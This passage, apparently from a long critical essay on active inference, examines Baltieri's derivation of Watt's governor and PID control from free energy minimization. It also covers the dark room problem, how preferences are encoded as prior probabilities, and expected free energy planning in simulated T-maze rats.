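F = ½[π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² − ln(π_z π_w)].

The symbols π_z and π_w are the precisions of the two kinds of noise, and μ′ is the estimated rate of change of x. As in the lizard example, F is mostly a sum of squared errors weighted by precision. One error is the gap between the observed angle and the estimate, and the other is the gap between the estimate and what the agent expects from the model's second line.

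The agent lowers F by gradient descent, which means changing each quantity in the direction that reduces F, at a rate proportional to the slope. Near equilibrium Baltieri and colleagues set μ′ to zero, and the rules for belief and for action become

dμ/dt = r_μ[π_z(ψ − μ) − π_w α²(μ − ψ₀)]
da/dt = −r_a (∂ψ/∂a) π_z(ψ − μ).

The learning rates r_μ and r_a set the speed of each adjustment, and ∂ψ/∂a is the change in the observed angle per unit of action.

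The observation pulls the belief one way and the target pulls it the other. Suppose something holds the arms at 50 degrees while the target is 60, and both precisions are 1. The belief then settles as follows:

| Pull towards the target, α | Believed angle | Error left for action to correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 55 | −5 |
| 10 | 59.9 | −9.9 |

With a weak pull toward the target, the belief follows the arms and leaves almost nothing to correct, so the model describes passive perception. With a strong pull, the belief stays near the target wherever the arms are, and only action can remove the error. The lizard's fixed 0.8 worked the same way.

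Baltieri and colleagues make α very large, which fixes μ at ψ₀. They then set the precision π_z to k/I, the learning rate r_a to 1 and the effect of action on observation to the constant sin ψ₀. The rule for action becomes

da/dt = −sin ψ₀ (k/I) Δψ,

which is the engine equation with a in place of the change in speed.

### What the fit leaves undetermined

In the rule for action, precision and learning rate appear only as a product. A precision of 2 with a learning rate of 1 produces the same motion as a precision of 1 with a learning rate of 2. No one could distinguish the two cases by measuring the engine's speed, although precision is supposed to express confidence in a sensor and learning rate only the speed of adjustment. The values of α, π_w and r_μ have dropped out, so any sufficiently strong pull gives the same result.

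Setting the precision to k/I also means that fitting a flywheel with twice the inertia halves the precision assigned to the arm angle, although the arms haven't changed. If a worn hinge makes the arms shake, a Bayesian controller that tracked its own noise would lower the precision and react less, whereas Watt's governor passes every shake on to the valve.

The meaning of the action, a, is also unclear. Baltieri and colleagues describe it as the valve opening, but a matches the engine's speed. If a were the valve opening, the valve would keep moving as long as the arms were off target, whereas in Watt's device each arm angle corresponds to one valve position.

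The derivation recovers the engine's equation and not the equation for the arms, whose mechanics it replaces with a constant. That omission matters to anyone running an engine. In the full linearized equations, a disturbance dies away only if

bI/m > 2G/ω₀,

where b is the friction constant and m is the mass of a ball. With too little friction, the speed swings more and more widely around its equilibrium. Neither b nor m appears in the rule for action, and if the arms really responded to speed by a fixed constant, every disturbance would die away. An engineer worried about oscillation would have to put the mechanics of the arms back in.

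Baltieri and colleagues note in a footnote that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it observes. This reading is arguably more natural, since the equation they recover is the engine's. They suggest that a definition of agency based on some asymmetry between agent and environment might decide between the two readings, but do not attempt one.

The target angle is the biggest problem for an account of purpose. Because cos ψ₀ equals G/k, the "preferred observation" falls from 60 degrees to 53 when the new looms start, although nobody has touched the governor. Baltieri and colleagues account for this by letting ψ₀ vary with the load. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that the target angle and speed are "modeling conveniences" and that the device does not aim at them. The governor could not hold the speed perfectly constant,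 because the arms admit more steam only when the engine runs more slowly. On Weinberger's analysis, the governor matches the steam supply to the work demanded across different loads.

Weinberger's correction is sound, though speed is still relevant. With the valve fixed, a heavier load would slow the engine much more than it does with the governor working, so speed would pass Powers's test for a controlled variable. But the governor keeps speed within a range, which the engineer set by choosing the gears and the length of the arms.

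### The same derivation for PID control

A year before the governor paper, Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, had applied the method to a far more common controller. They report that more than 90 per cent of industrial controllers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control or a version without the derivative part. If e is the target value minus the measured value, the controller's output is

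u = K_P e + K_I ∫e dt + K_D de/dt.

In a car's cruise control, the first term responds to the current error in speed. The second responds to the error accumulated over time, so on a long hill it keeps adding throttle until the car is back at the set speed. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshoot.

Baltieri and Buckley's generative model covers the observed quantity, its rate of change and the rate of change of that rate, each with its own precision. They again assume a very strong pull to the target, with α at 100,000 in their simulations, and a constant effect of action on observation. For a fixed target, minimizing free energy gives

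da/dt = π₀ e + π₁ de/dt + π₂ d²e/dt².

Differentiating the PID formula gives

du/dt = K_I e + K_P de/dt + K_D d²e/dt².

The precision of the observation therefore corresponds to the integral gain K_I, the precision of its rate of change to K_P, and the remaining precision to K_D.

They also used the correspondence to build a controller for a simulated car. With a target of 10 kilometres an hour, the car returned to that speed after a disturbance such as a gust of wind. They then let the controller adjust its own gains by minimizing free energy, and stopped the adjustment before applying a disturbance. Across 20 simulated cars with different starting gains, the adjustment reduced the total error that followed the disturbance but increased sensitivity to measurement noise. In an ordinary PID controller, it is hard to tune the response to a new target independently of the response to a disturbance.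 In their model, changing π_w altered how quickly the car adopted a new target speed without changing its response to wind.

The tuning rule is better evidence for the usefulness of active inference than the governor is, because an engineer can compare it with existing rules and reject it if it performs worse. It is still evidence about a design method, and rewriting the formula of a factory controller with hand-set gains does not give the controller beliefs.

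### Whose model is it?

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the generative model belongs to the observer. Looking inside a governor for z, w or a large α would be a "category mistake", because these terms express a scientist's uncertainty and assumptions. They compare the case with Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electrons without implying that an electron calculates its distance from the other. They use the physicist E. T. Jaynes's term "mind projection fallacy" for taking features of one's own description to be objects in the world.

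They extend the warning to brains, where they think much of the evidence is merely consistent with generative models. They also extend it to philosophers who read Markov blankets as real boundaries of the mind. A similar equivalence exists for neural networks, so the dispute applies to them too.

Realists about generative models hold that some systems, especially brains, contain them. To explain a lizard's basking, a realist would need to find the physical states that carry its predictions and errors, and show that changing them changes the animal's behaviour. Bechtel calls this mechanistic explanation, because it breaks an activity into operations and locates them in a system's parts. Instrumentalists, including Baltieri and colleagues, treat a generative model as a tool for describing and predicting behaviour. They can consider an account successful if it connects many systems or predicts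 well, whatever those systems contain.

An instrumentalist might defend the governor derivation as what Bechtel calls covering-law explanation, which derives a phenomenon from a general law and particular conditions. It is a weak example because Baltieri and colleagues chose the conditions to reproduce an equation they already had. The derivation gives the right answer for a heavier flywheel only because they wrote the flywheel's inertia into the precision.

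The better defence is that a common language lets people carry results from one field to another. Baltieri and colleagues make this case themselves, citing links to the good regulator theorem, control theory and Powers's control of perception. *A tale of two densities* (2019) argues that an organism's generative model functions as a control system that keeps the organism within the bounds it needs to survive. Seth's *Inference to the Best Prediction* similarly holds that the best predictions are those that make control possible. *Active Inference and Functional Parametrisation* borrows differential flatness from nonlinear control to help build generative models suited to control. If a system has this property, an engineer can work out its states and inputs from a few outputs and their derivatives.

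In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes argues that a thermostat is easier to understand as feedback control than as a device that "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. He is right about thermostats, and the same is true of Watt's governor. The probabilistic language is more likely to be worth the effort when a controller has to combine noisy sensors or estimate something it cannot measure.

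*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary by Seth and co-authors, proposes a distinction that both sides could use. An observer may interpret a governor as *being* a model of its environment, whereas a brain may *have* a model that it uses to perform inference. According to the commentary, the claim that a system has a model is warranted when it leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it.

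Van Gelder's imaginary computational governor shows how such a test could work. Suppose an engineer programmed one with the two-line generative model and tuned it so that, near equilibrium, the engine moved exactly as it does under Watt's device. The free energy equations would describe both machines equally well. But the programmed governor would store its estimate of the arm angle in memory, and if the engineer overwrote that number, the controller would respond even though the arms had not moved. Watt's governor has no separate estimate to overwrite. Baltieri and colleagues are therefore right about the governor, but they go too far in calling it generally misleading to treat generative models as internal. Finding out whether an animal has a separate estimate, as the programmed machine does, would take experiments on the animal.

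## The dark room: where the goals come from

Nobody chose a person's goals the way an engineer sets a governor's target speed, so the free energy account has to explain where they come from. Critics usually raise the question with a thought experiment about an agent that only minimizes surprise and lives in a house with a dark, soundproof cellar. Upstairs the phone may ring or the neighbour's dog may bark, but in the cellar nothing happens, and within a minute or two the agent can predict every sensation it will have. It should therefore go into the cellar and stay there.

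Animals do not behave like this, and advocates of the theory have heard the objection from the start. *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an early paper in which friends and colleagues "invariably respond" that, in that case, they should close their eyes or head for a dark room. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection, in a passage quoted in a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. He calls staying in the room a biological dead end and concludes that perception and action must do more than reduce surprise.

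### Surprising to whom?

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* with a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston distinguishes the entropy of an animal's sensations, H(s), from their average surprise under the animal's model m, which he writes H(s|m). The entropy measures how varied the sensations are, whatever the animal expects, while the average surprise also depends on its expectations. A dark room makes the entropy small, but the free energy principle is about surprise under the model.

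Suppose a meadow offers four sights equally often, while a dark room offers only darkness. A surface animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and divides the other 0.95 equally among the four sights. A cave animal's model gives darkness 0.95 and each sight 0.0125. In nats:

| Place | Entropy of sensations | Average surprise, surface animal | Average surprise, cave animal |
|---|---|---|---|
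| Dark room | 0 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Meadow | 1.39 | 1.44 | 4.38 |

The surface animal will leave the dark room for the meadow because it finds the meadow less surprising, even though the meadow is more varied. The cave animal will stay in the dark. Friston, Thornton and Clark point out that such animals exist, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat, unlike a human, might expect to spend long periods in a dark room. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) dismisses the dark-room problem as a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

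That argument is too quick because the answer depends entirely on the 0.05, as Thornton argues in the conversation. If an agent may have any model at all, agents reduce their surprise by definition. If it has no substantive model and goes only by how often raw sensations occur, the theory again predicts that it will seek the dark room. Thornton imagines four robot cameras at a football match that all minimize surprise but assign probabilities to pixels in different ways. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another does nothing because it expects images to consist of blobs. The third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag, and the fourth recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

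Friston answers that natural selection, or a designer, would keep the robot with the lowest average free energy, and that the principle therefore prescribes one optimal agent for each environment. Clark objects that many kinds of animal share a wood, each adapted in its own way. Friston replies that one could still rank them by average surprise, which is the entropy of their sensations over time. But this ranking raises the dark room problem again. Even an animal whose model fits its life perfectly has an average surprise equal to the entropy of its sensations, which is 1.39 nats in the meadow and 0 in the dark. If selection favoured only low average surprise, it would favour the most predictable life available. It did not, because people starve in dark rooms, a fact about metabolism that has to be added to the theory from biology.

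### Predictable hunger

*The Problems with Prediction* (2017) treats the dark room as a set of related concerns rather than a single argument. In 2020, Sun and Firestone, two psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, revived several of these concerns in *The Dark Room Problem*. They were criticizing predictive processing, the closely related theory that the mind's core aim is to minimize its prediction errors.

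Sun and Firestone, following the philosopher Colin Klein, argue that hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, because it gets steadily worse until the person dies. Most people's first thought is that hunger would make anyone leave the room, but a theory with only prediction errors has to explain why a person would act on hunger they can predict.

Sun and Firestone accept that the creature's own model can explain why it leaves the room, since a person who predicts "I don't linger in dark rooms" can make the prediction true by leaving. But they worry that this kind of reply could explain any behaviour. B. F. Skinner held that rewards shape all behaviour, and when Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them, Skinner answered that they reward themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or so elastic that it could cover any behaviour.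 Sun and Firestone see the same danger in saying that we dance because we predict that we won't stay still.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that a creature must make optimistic predictions to act at all. The body still "expects" adequate blood glucose during a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. They also cite placebo studies in which relief varied with how confident experimenters had made people that it was coming. They claim that the theory is testable because, once a researcher specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, the organism's behaviour must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

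In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues answer that an agent minimizing prediction error over the long run should gather information now, even if leaving the dark room temporarily increases its errors. They concede that this may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. Like Ramstead, though, they expect only specific models to be testable, not the principle itself.

Sun and Firestone responded to both replies in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They add a nutrient drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that every bodily expectation comes true. An agent that was optimistic only about its body should stay in this "Homeostatic Room" permanently, but most people would still want to leave. If the agent's optimism also covers seeing friends and going on hikes, its predictions become a list of what the person wants. An ascetic's list would be different,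 because an ascetic has different desires. They also object to the appeal to curiosity, since a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-planned trip has little time left to benefit from better predictions.

This response seems right. Physiologists can check the claim in the famine example, but the room with the drip shows how little of human life that claim covers. The placebo evidence shows that expectations can affect the body, but it does not show that desires are expectations, because patients who expect relief also want it. In the nocebo effect, patients who expect more pain tend to feel more, although they want less. The claim of testability takes the initial expectations for granted, when the dispute is about where they come from.

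### Writing a preference as a probability

Modellers build optimism into an agent by writing its preferences as prior probabilities. Suppose finding food has a utility of 2 and finding none has a utility of 0. To turn a utility u(o) into a probability, raise e to that power and divide by the total over all possible observations:

p(o) = exp(u(o)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(u) over all observations.

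Here exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so Z is 8.39. Food gets a probability of 0.88 and no food gets 0.12. Their surprises are 0.13 and 2.13 nats, which differ by 2, exactly as the utilities do. This happens for any utilities, because taking logarithms gives

−ln p(o) = ln Z − u(o).

Surprise is a constant minus utility, so the least surprising observation has the most utility. The same relation holds for the averages when a plan's outcome is uncertain. If the constant is 2.13, a plan that leads to food 70 per cent of the time, with an average utility of 1.4, has an average surprise of 2.13 minus 1.4, or 0.73.

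Like the lizard's 0.8, the 0.88 would be the same for an animal in a desert with no food for miles, so it is not a forecast. Taking logarithms converts the probabilities back into utilities, so an agent that scores plans only by average surprise would always agree with one that scores them by average utility. The number is therefore not evidence for either theory. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, accepts that in practice such a prior works much like a reward function.

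The conversion also does not fix the scale of the utilities. With utilities of 10 and 0, the ranking is unchanged, but food now has a probability of 0.99995, and its absence is 10 nats more surprising than its presence. An agent that also wanted to learn about its surroundings would then give up much less food to do so.

The planning equations also contain a forecast. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy use, starts with the probability of an outcome given a plan and replaces it in one place with p(o|C), where C is a list of preferences. The original distribution represents what the household will probably get from a plan, and p(o|C) represents what it would like to get. The 2018 paper with the bat shows that minimizing free energy without preferences gives the best fit to the evidence, while adding preferences moves the minimum towards what the agent values.

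### Wanting without expecting

Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge should drop the belief if they find none, but someone who wants milk should go to the shop. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. Active inference theorists say that a single kind of state, prediction, serves as both belief and desire. Sun and Firestone quote Clark's version, in which wanting a glass of water now is predicting that one is drinking it now. They ask why a thirsty person would then get up, when changing the prediction would remove the prediction error just as well.

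The best answer comes from the control of movement. When a person lifts a glass, the brain must specify how the arm will feel as it rises. In active inference, this specification is a prediction, held with such high precision that the muscles move the arm to match it before the brain can revise it. The prediction both represents the movement and helps cause it. The proposal is plausible for movement, and it resembles Powers's idea that organisms control their perceptions.

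Van de Cruys and colleagues extend this to larger goals by treating direction of fit as a matter of degree, set by precision. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz has a goal, but if she keeps doing badly, she may lower her expectations until the goal becomes a belief about her ability. A hunger striker's political commitment temporarily has higher precision than the body's predictions about food. This is a better answer than the claim that some predictions never change, because Klein had pointed out that people on a fast do change their expectations about eating. But for Van de Cruys and colleagues, precision reflects the agent's confidence that it can bring about the expected state, and people don't always want things in proportion to that confidence. For example, a patient with a one-in-twenty chance of a cure may want it more than anything else.

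Sun and Firestone's strongest case is a person who predicts something and tries to prevent it. Someone who usually drinks too much on nights out predicts they will do it again, so they leave most of their cash at home. If predictions drive actions that make them true, predicting drunkenness should make this person drink more.

Some numbers show what an active inference theorist could reply. Suppose this person has drunk too much on 80 per cent of past Fridays, and that leaving the cash at home would cut the chance to 30 per cent. One agent takes its prior from those Fridays, while another gets its prior from a utility of 2 for staying sober and 0 for drinking too much. Both score a plan by its average surprise:

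| Plan | Chance of drinking too much | Average surprise, prior from past Fridays | Average surprise, prior from utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cash | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| Leave it at home | 0.3 | 1.19 | 0.73 |

The agent whose prior records its own habits takes the cash, because a sober Friday would surprise it. The other agent leaves the cash at home, and can do so while accurately predicting that it would drink too much if it took the money. Active inference can therefore handle Sun and Firestone's case, but only by separating what the agent expects from what it prefers, which is the old distinction between belief and desire with both written as probabilities.

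Kiefer thinks the separation is just a convenience of many simulations and "not a deep feature of active inference". In a unified version, the preference distribution is the predictive model itself, averaged over the agent's possible actions. But if that model has learned from past Fridays, the average will reflect them, and the agent will take the cash. Protecting the model from the evidence would only turn it back into a preference. Taylor kept desire and belief apart in 1950, and the later mathematics doesn't show that he was wrong to.

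The brain might still use a single kind of state, whatever the equations allow, and only evidence about its mechanisms could settle that. In an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) doubts that a system passing only errors upwards could work fast enough. Klein imagines opening the front door to find an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain has to guess again and again. An error signal detailed enough to identify the elephant at once would carry as much information as the image itself. Klein grants that the trade-off sometimes favours prediction, as in some kinds of motor control.

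### What sets the priors

Natural selection is a good explanation of where some preferences come from. A lizard that let itself freeze would leave few descendants, so selection could have favoured a preference for warmth.

Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'* (2017), asks how much of human purpose this explains. Someone under a scalding shower has excellent evidence that the water is too hot. An honest scientist would accept that conclusion, but the bather turns the tap. Bruineberg therefore compares the brain to a "crooked scientist" who is committed to the theory "I am alive" and manipulates the world until the evidence fits it. Seth's cybernetic version of active inference explains the bather's response well because it ties predictions to Ashby's essential variables, such as body temperature.

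But Bruineberg argues that the cybernetic version covers only purposes that serve bodily regulation. An academic may skip dinner to finish a paper, against the body's needs, and no fact about metabolism determines how the last sentence should end. A defender could reply that the paper helps earn the salary that buys dinners, but that wouldn't explain why the academic cares about the last sentence. Bruineberg is right that bodily regulation leaves most human goals unexplained.

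Bruineberg's answer is that people acquire such goals by taking part in social practices. But ordinary learning from experience can't supply them, because it gives an agent the statistics of the actual world, and active inference requires those of a better one. In a passage Bruineberg quotes, Friston suggests that an agent can learn the statistics of "an optimal world" created by teachers, parents and others of its kind. This seems true of a child learning football, but the teachers had to get their idea of good football from somewhere, so teaching doesn't explain how the first goals arose. Bruineberg admits that the theory's account of how agents learn optimistic priors was underdeveloped.

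In *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control*, Moreno-Bote (2026) treats homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal conditions, as the problem of making a set of desired observations as probable as possible. The free energy approach minimizes an upper bound on surprise, but Moreno-Bote shows that maximizing the probability directly gives a better solution to the original problem. In general, minimizing a bound can favour the wrong option. If one action has a surprise of 1.0 and a free energy of 1.6, and another has a surprise of 1.2 and a free energy of 1.3, an agent comparing free energies picks the second action, even though it is more surprising. Moreno-Bote's result is awkward for the thesis about purpose because the desired observations make the behaviour goal-directed, and free energy is just one way of pursuing them. Both methods take the desired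 observations as given.

In simulations, the modeller supplies the goals. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, complain that researchers have given hardly any attention to how they do this. They compared four agents learning to navigate a small grid. The agents differed in whether their preference for the goal was strong or weak, and in whether they also had preferences for intermediate steps. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment. The modeller's choice of prior preferences can therefore change the balance between pursuing a goal and learning.

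In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) placed an agent on a grid of 25 squares with food sources in opposite corners, either of which could be empty. Each step used one unit of energy. They tried to assume as little as possible, using a prior that made running out of energy improbable and treated all other states alike. When the agent always chose the action with the lowest expected free energy, it settled beside one food source and mostly stayed there. That spot was safe, and it was where the agent could tell for certain whether the source had food. This behavior resembles Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room, although Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect such agents to explore more in environments with more to learn.

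They compared the active inference agent with one that had no preferences over observations and tried only to keep as many different futures open as possible. This agent also looked for food when its energy ran low. After they made the active inference agent's choices more random, so that the two lived about equally long, the agent without preferences travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, against 3.8 for the active inference agent. It avoided starvation because an agent with no energy can only stay where it is, and so has only one possible future. Kiefer had already argued that agents of this type have an implicit survival constraint. In this grid, the modellers created that constraint by deciding that an agent without energy could no longer move.

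## A rat in a T-maze: planning by expected free energy

Someone who leaves most of their cash at home before a night out has compared two plans and picked one. Watt's governor and the torpedo respond only to their present state, so they don't compare plans. Active inference theorists model this kind of choice by scoring each plan with a quantity called expected free energy. Their standard demonstration is a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze.

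The rat starts at the centre. One upper arm holds food and the other gives a foot shock, but the rat does not know which is which. The lower arm holds only a cue that indicates where the food is. The rat has two moves and cannot leave an upper arm once it has entered, so it can either gamble on an upper arm at once or use its first move to check the cue. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, used a milder version in which the wrong arm usually had no food. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, added the shock. The task is still popular, and *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, which presents a software library, uses it as the worked example.

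### Scoring a plan

The expected free energy of a plan is

G = −E[ln p(o|C)] − E[KL(q(s|o) || q(s))].

The averages are taken over the observations the agent predicts it will make if it follows the plan. As in the household energy model, the distribution p(o|C) encodes the agent's preferences, so the first term is the expected surprise of the plan's outcomes relative to those preferences. In the second term, q(s) stands for the agent's beliefs about the hidden state before an observation and q(s|o) for its beliefs afterwards. The average distance between them is the expected information gain. Lower scores are better, so a plan does well if it leads to preferred observations or teaches the agent a lot.

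Suppose the odds are 50:50, the cue and the arms are perfectly reliable, and the log-preferences are +2 for food, −2 for a shock and 0 for anything else. (Turning these into proper probabilities would add the same constant to the score of every two-move plan, so we can leave it out.) A rat that goes straight to an arm has an expected log-preference of 0, because food and shock are equally likely. A rat that reads the cue first and follows it always gets food, so its expected log-preference is 2. Both rats find out where the food is, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

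| Plan | Expected log-preference | Information gain | G | G if all preferences are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go straight to an arm | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Read the cue, then go where it points | 2 | 0.69 | −2.69 | −0.69 |

The same quantity has a second form:

G = KL(q(o) || p(o|C)) + E[H(p(o|s))].

The first term, risk, measures how far the agent's predicted observations, q(o), are from its preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. In *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (2023), the centre of the maze also gives a "left" or "right" signal, but at random. The rat predicts the two signals with equal probability at both the centre and the cue, so the risk is the same. Knowing where the food is would let the rat predict the signal at the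 cue but would not help at the centre, so the ambiguity is zero at the cue and 0.69 nats at the centre. The cue is therefore better by 0.69 nats, the same difference as when calculated from information gain.

The two forms are equal if the preferences are over observations and the agent updates its beliefs exactly. *Sophisticated Inference* shows that when the preferences are over hidden states instead, the risk grows by an extra term that is never negative. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), an attempt to unify the formulations in the literature, also has to assume that the agent's forecast and its preferences share a likelihood. The "expected free energy" being minimized may therefore differ slightly from one paper to another.

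### Who else would read the cue?

The rat detours to the cue because doing so leads to food. The information term doesn't explain the detour, since both plans that enter an arm gain 0.69 nats and the term cancels. The table therefore doesn't support the contrast that *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* draws between an information-seeking agent, which inspects the cue, and a purely goal-directed one, which heads straight for an arm. A reward maximizer will also read the cue, provided that it tracks its own uncertainty and can plan different actions for different signals.

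*Making the Environment an Informative Place* says, more accurately, that the agents that gamble are those with no notion of their uncertainty about the maze, and that at first they miss the food half the time. *Active inference and learning* mentions the exception in a parenthesis, calling reward-based schemes belief-free "unless one uses a belief MDP", which is a decision problem whose states include what the agent believes. This exception is large because it covers the standard treatment of decisions under partial information.

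The contrast probably arose because early active inference agents scored fixed sequences of moves. "Cue, then left" has an expected log-preference of 0, and so does "cue, then right". *Sophisticated Inference* says the game was engineered to confound Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence has the same expected payoff. That holds only for fixed sequences, not for the plan "cue, then wherever it points". If an agent is limited to fixed sequences, curiosity does determine its choice, though by a small margin. In the 2016 simulation the arms were 98 per cent reliable, so visiting one would yield 0.60 nats of information about the food's location, compared with 0.69 for the cue.

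*Sophisticated Inference* removes the limitation. Its agent considers each observation that a move might produce, works out what it would then believe, scores its next moves using those beliefs, and averages the results. In a simulation of 32 trials, with the food always on the left after the first couple of trials, a rat that planned two moves ahead read the cue until trial 16 and then went directly to the food. A rat that planned one move ahead switched at trial 10. When Friston and colleagues made the cue slightly unpleasant, the two-move planner still read it, but the one-move planner stayed at the centre and learned nothing.

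A rat simulated without the information term sometimes sat at the centre doing nothing. But that rat planned only one move ahead, so the simulation shows what happens to a short-sighted reward maximizer. The fair comparison would have been with a reward maximizer that planned two moves ahead using its beliefs.

### Information for its own sake

Curiosity affects the choice of plan even when information is useless. The last column of the table shows the case where food, shock and everything else are equally preferred. The expected-free-energy agent still prefers finding out where the food is to staying put, but it is indifferent between learning this from the cue and learning it from a shock. The reward maximizer is indifferent among all three plans. If the upper arms were closed off, the expected-free-energy agent would accept a cue up to 0.69 nats less preferred than the centre just to learn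 where the food is.

*Sophisticated Inference* has a larger example on a grid of 64 squares, some of which give mild shocks. One rat had no preferred location and did not know which squares gave shocks. It visited nearly every square in 64 moves. A second rat, scored only on its preferences, made one move, then returned to its safe starting square and stayed there, in effect finding a dark room. The first rat kept exploring because its score also included the information term.

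Friston and colleagues (2016) see an advantage in measuring both preferences and information in nats, because an agent can then add them without an arbitrary conversion factor. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the modeller still sets the relative weight of the two when choosing the scale of the preferences.

Rodents in T-mazes often hesitate at the junction during early trials, as if trying out the alternatives, and later run straight through. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* reproduced this pattern in simulation. Deliberation has epistemic value only while the animal is unsure of its situation. Changing the model's parameters altered how quickly the hesitation faded but not the overall pattern. The result is encouraging, but a reward maximizer that tracks its beliefs would also stop seeking information once it knew where the food was. A more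 revealing experiment would offer the animal a cue that it could not act on. Even a rat that sought out such a cue might only be a reward maximizer that also values information, which is roughly what the formula for G describes.

### Trying out moves in a model

Friston and colleagues (2020) also placed a preferred location at the centre of the 64-square grid, with squares that gave shocks in the way. A rat that planned one, two or three moves ahead got as near as it could and stopped at the barrier, because every short excursion looked worse than staying put. A rat that planned four moves ahead took the shortest safe route, which was eight moves long and led away from the target for part of the way. The rat already knew where the shocks were, and the simulation scored it on preferences alone, so its success came from searching further ahead rather than from curiosity.

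Craik proposed this kind of internal search in 1943. Active inference covers purpose with internal search as well as the control without search that Baltieri and colleagues found in Watt's governor. A system can therefore be called an active inference agent whether or not it searches internally.

With five possible moves at each step, there are 390,625 sequences of eight moves. To reduce the computation, the rat drops any branch whose probability falls below one in sixteen.

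### Where does the formula come from?

The name "expected free energy" suggests variational free energy averaged over future outcomes, and the usual argument for the quantity treats it that way. According to this argument, a system that minimizes free energy must expect to keep doing so, and must therefore expect to choose plans that will keep free energy low. If the argument works, curiosity follows from the free energy principle and doesn't have to be added as a separate assumption.

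Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked whether it works. They wrote out variational free energy for a future moment, averaged over the observations that a plan might produce, and compared it with the standard formula:

free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p(o,s|C)]
expected free energy = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s|C)]

Here p(o,s|C) is a generative model biased towards the agent's preferences. The formulas differ in one place. The first uses the agent's beliefs after the observation, as ordinary variational free energy does, and the second uses its beliefs before. Subtracting one from the other gives

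expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain.

On this argument, G contains an information term because the information gain was subtracted from the free energy of the future. In the T-maze, with exact beliefs and preferences attached to observations, the free energy of the future equals the expected surprise. It is 0 for staying, 0 for going straight to an arm and −2 for reading the cue first, which are the reward maximizer's scores with the sign reversed. Subtracting the information gains gives the values of G in the table.

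The subtraction also removes the formula's original justification. Minimizing variational free energy makes sense because it is an upper bound on surprise, and the free energy of the future is likewise an upper bound on expected surprise. But expected free energy usually lies below expected surprise, and an agent that seeks information pushes it further below.

Millidge and colleagues also argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because one of the two terms they split it into penalises information gain. Whether it discourages exploration depends on how the modeller writes preferences into the model. If the preferences are attached to observations, as in the T-maze, the other term contains an equal and opposite amount, so the agent neither seeks nor avoids information for its own sake.

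They propose replacing G with the "free energy of the expected future", which measures how far the agent's predictions about states and observations are from what it desires. This keeps the information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the agent has made an observation. It also needs two generative models, an accurate one for prediction and a biased one for preference, so it brings back the old separation of belief from desire. In the T-maze it gives the same scores as G. When observations are noisy, though, it gives better scores to places where the agent cannot predict what it will see. By this formula, watching someone toss a fair coin is worth 0.69 nats, the same as reading the cue, even though the rat learns nothing from the coin.

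One reply from defenders of expected free energy is to put it into the prior. *Sophisticated Inference* gives the agent a prior belief that it will follow plans with low expected free energy, and minimizing a more general free energy then leads it to choose such plans. The mathematics is fine, but the curiosity now comes from the prior, which still needs to be justified. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) presents planning by expected free energy as a form of variational free energy minimization, as part of its argument that engineers should use a single objective for perception, learning and control. A derivation of this kind has to be judged by what it assumes about the agent's model, because Millidge and colleagues' subtraction is an identity and holds whatever the derivation.

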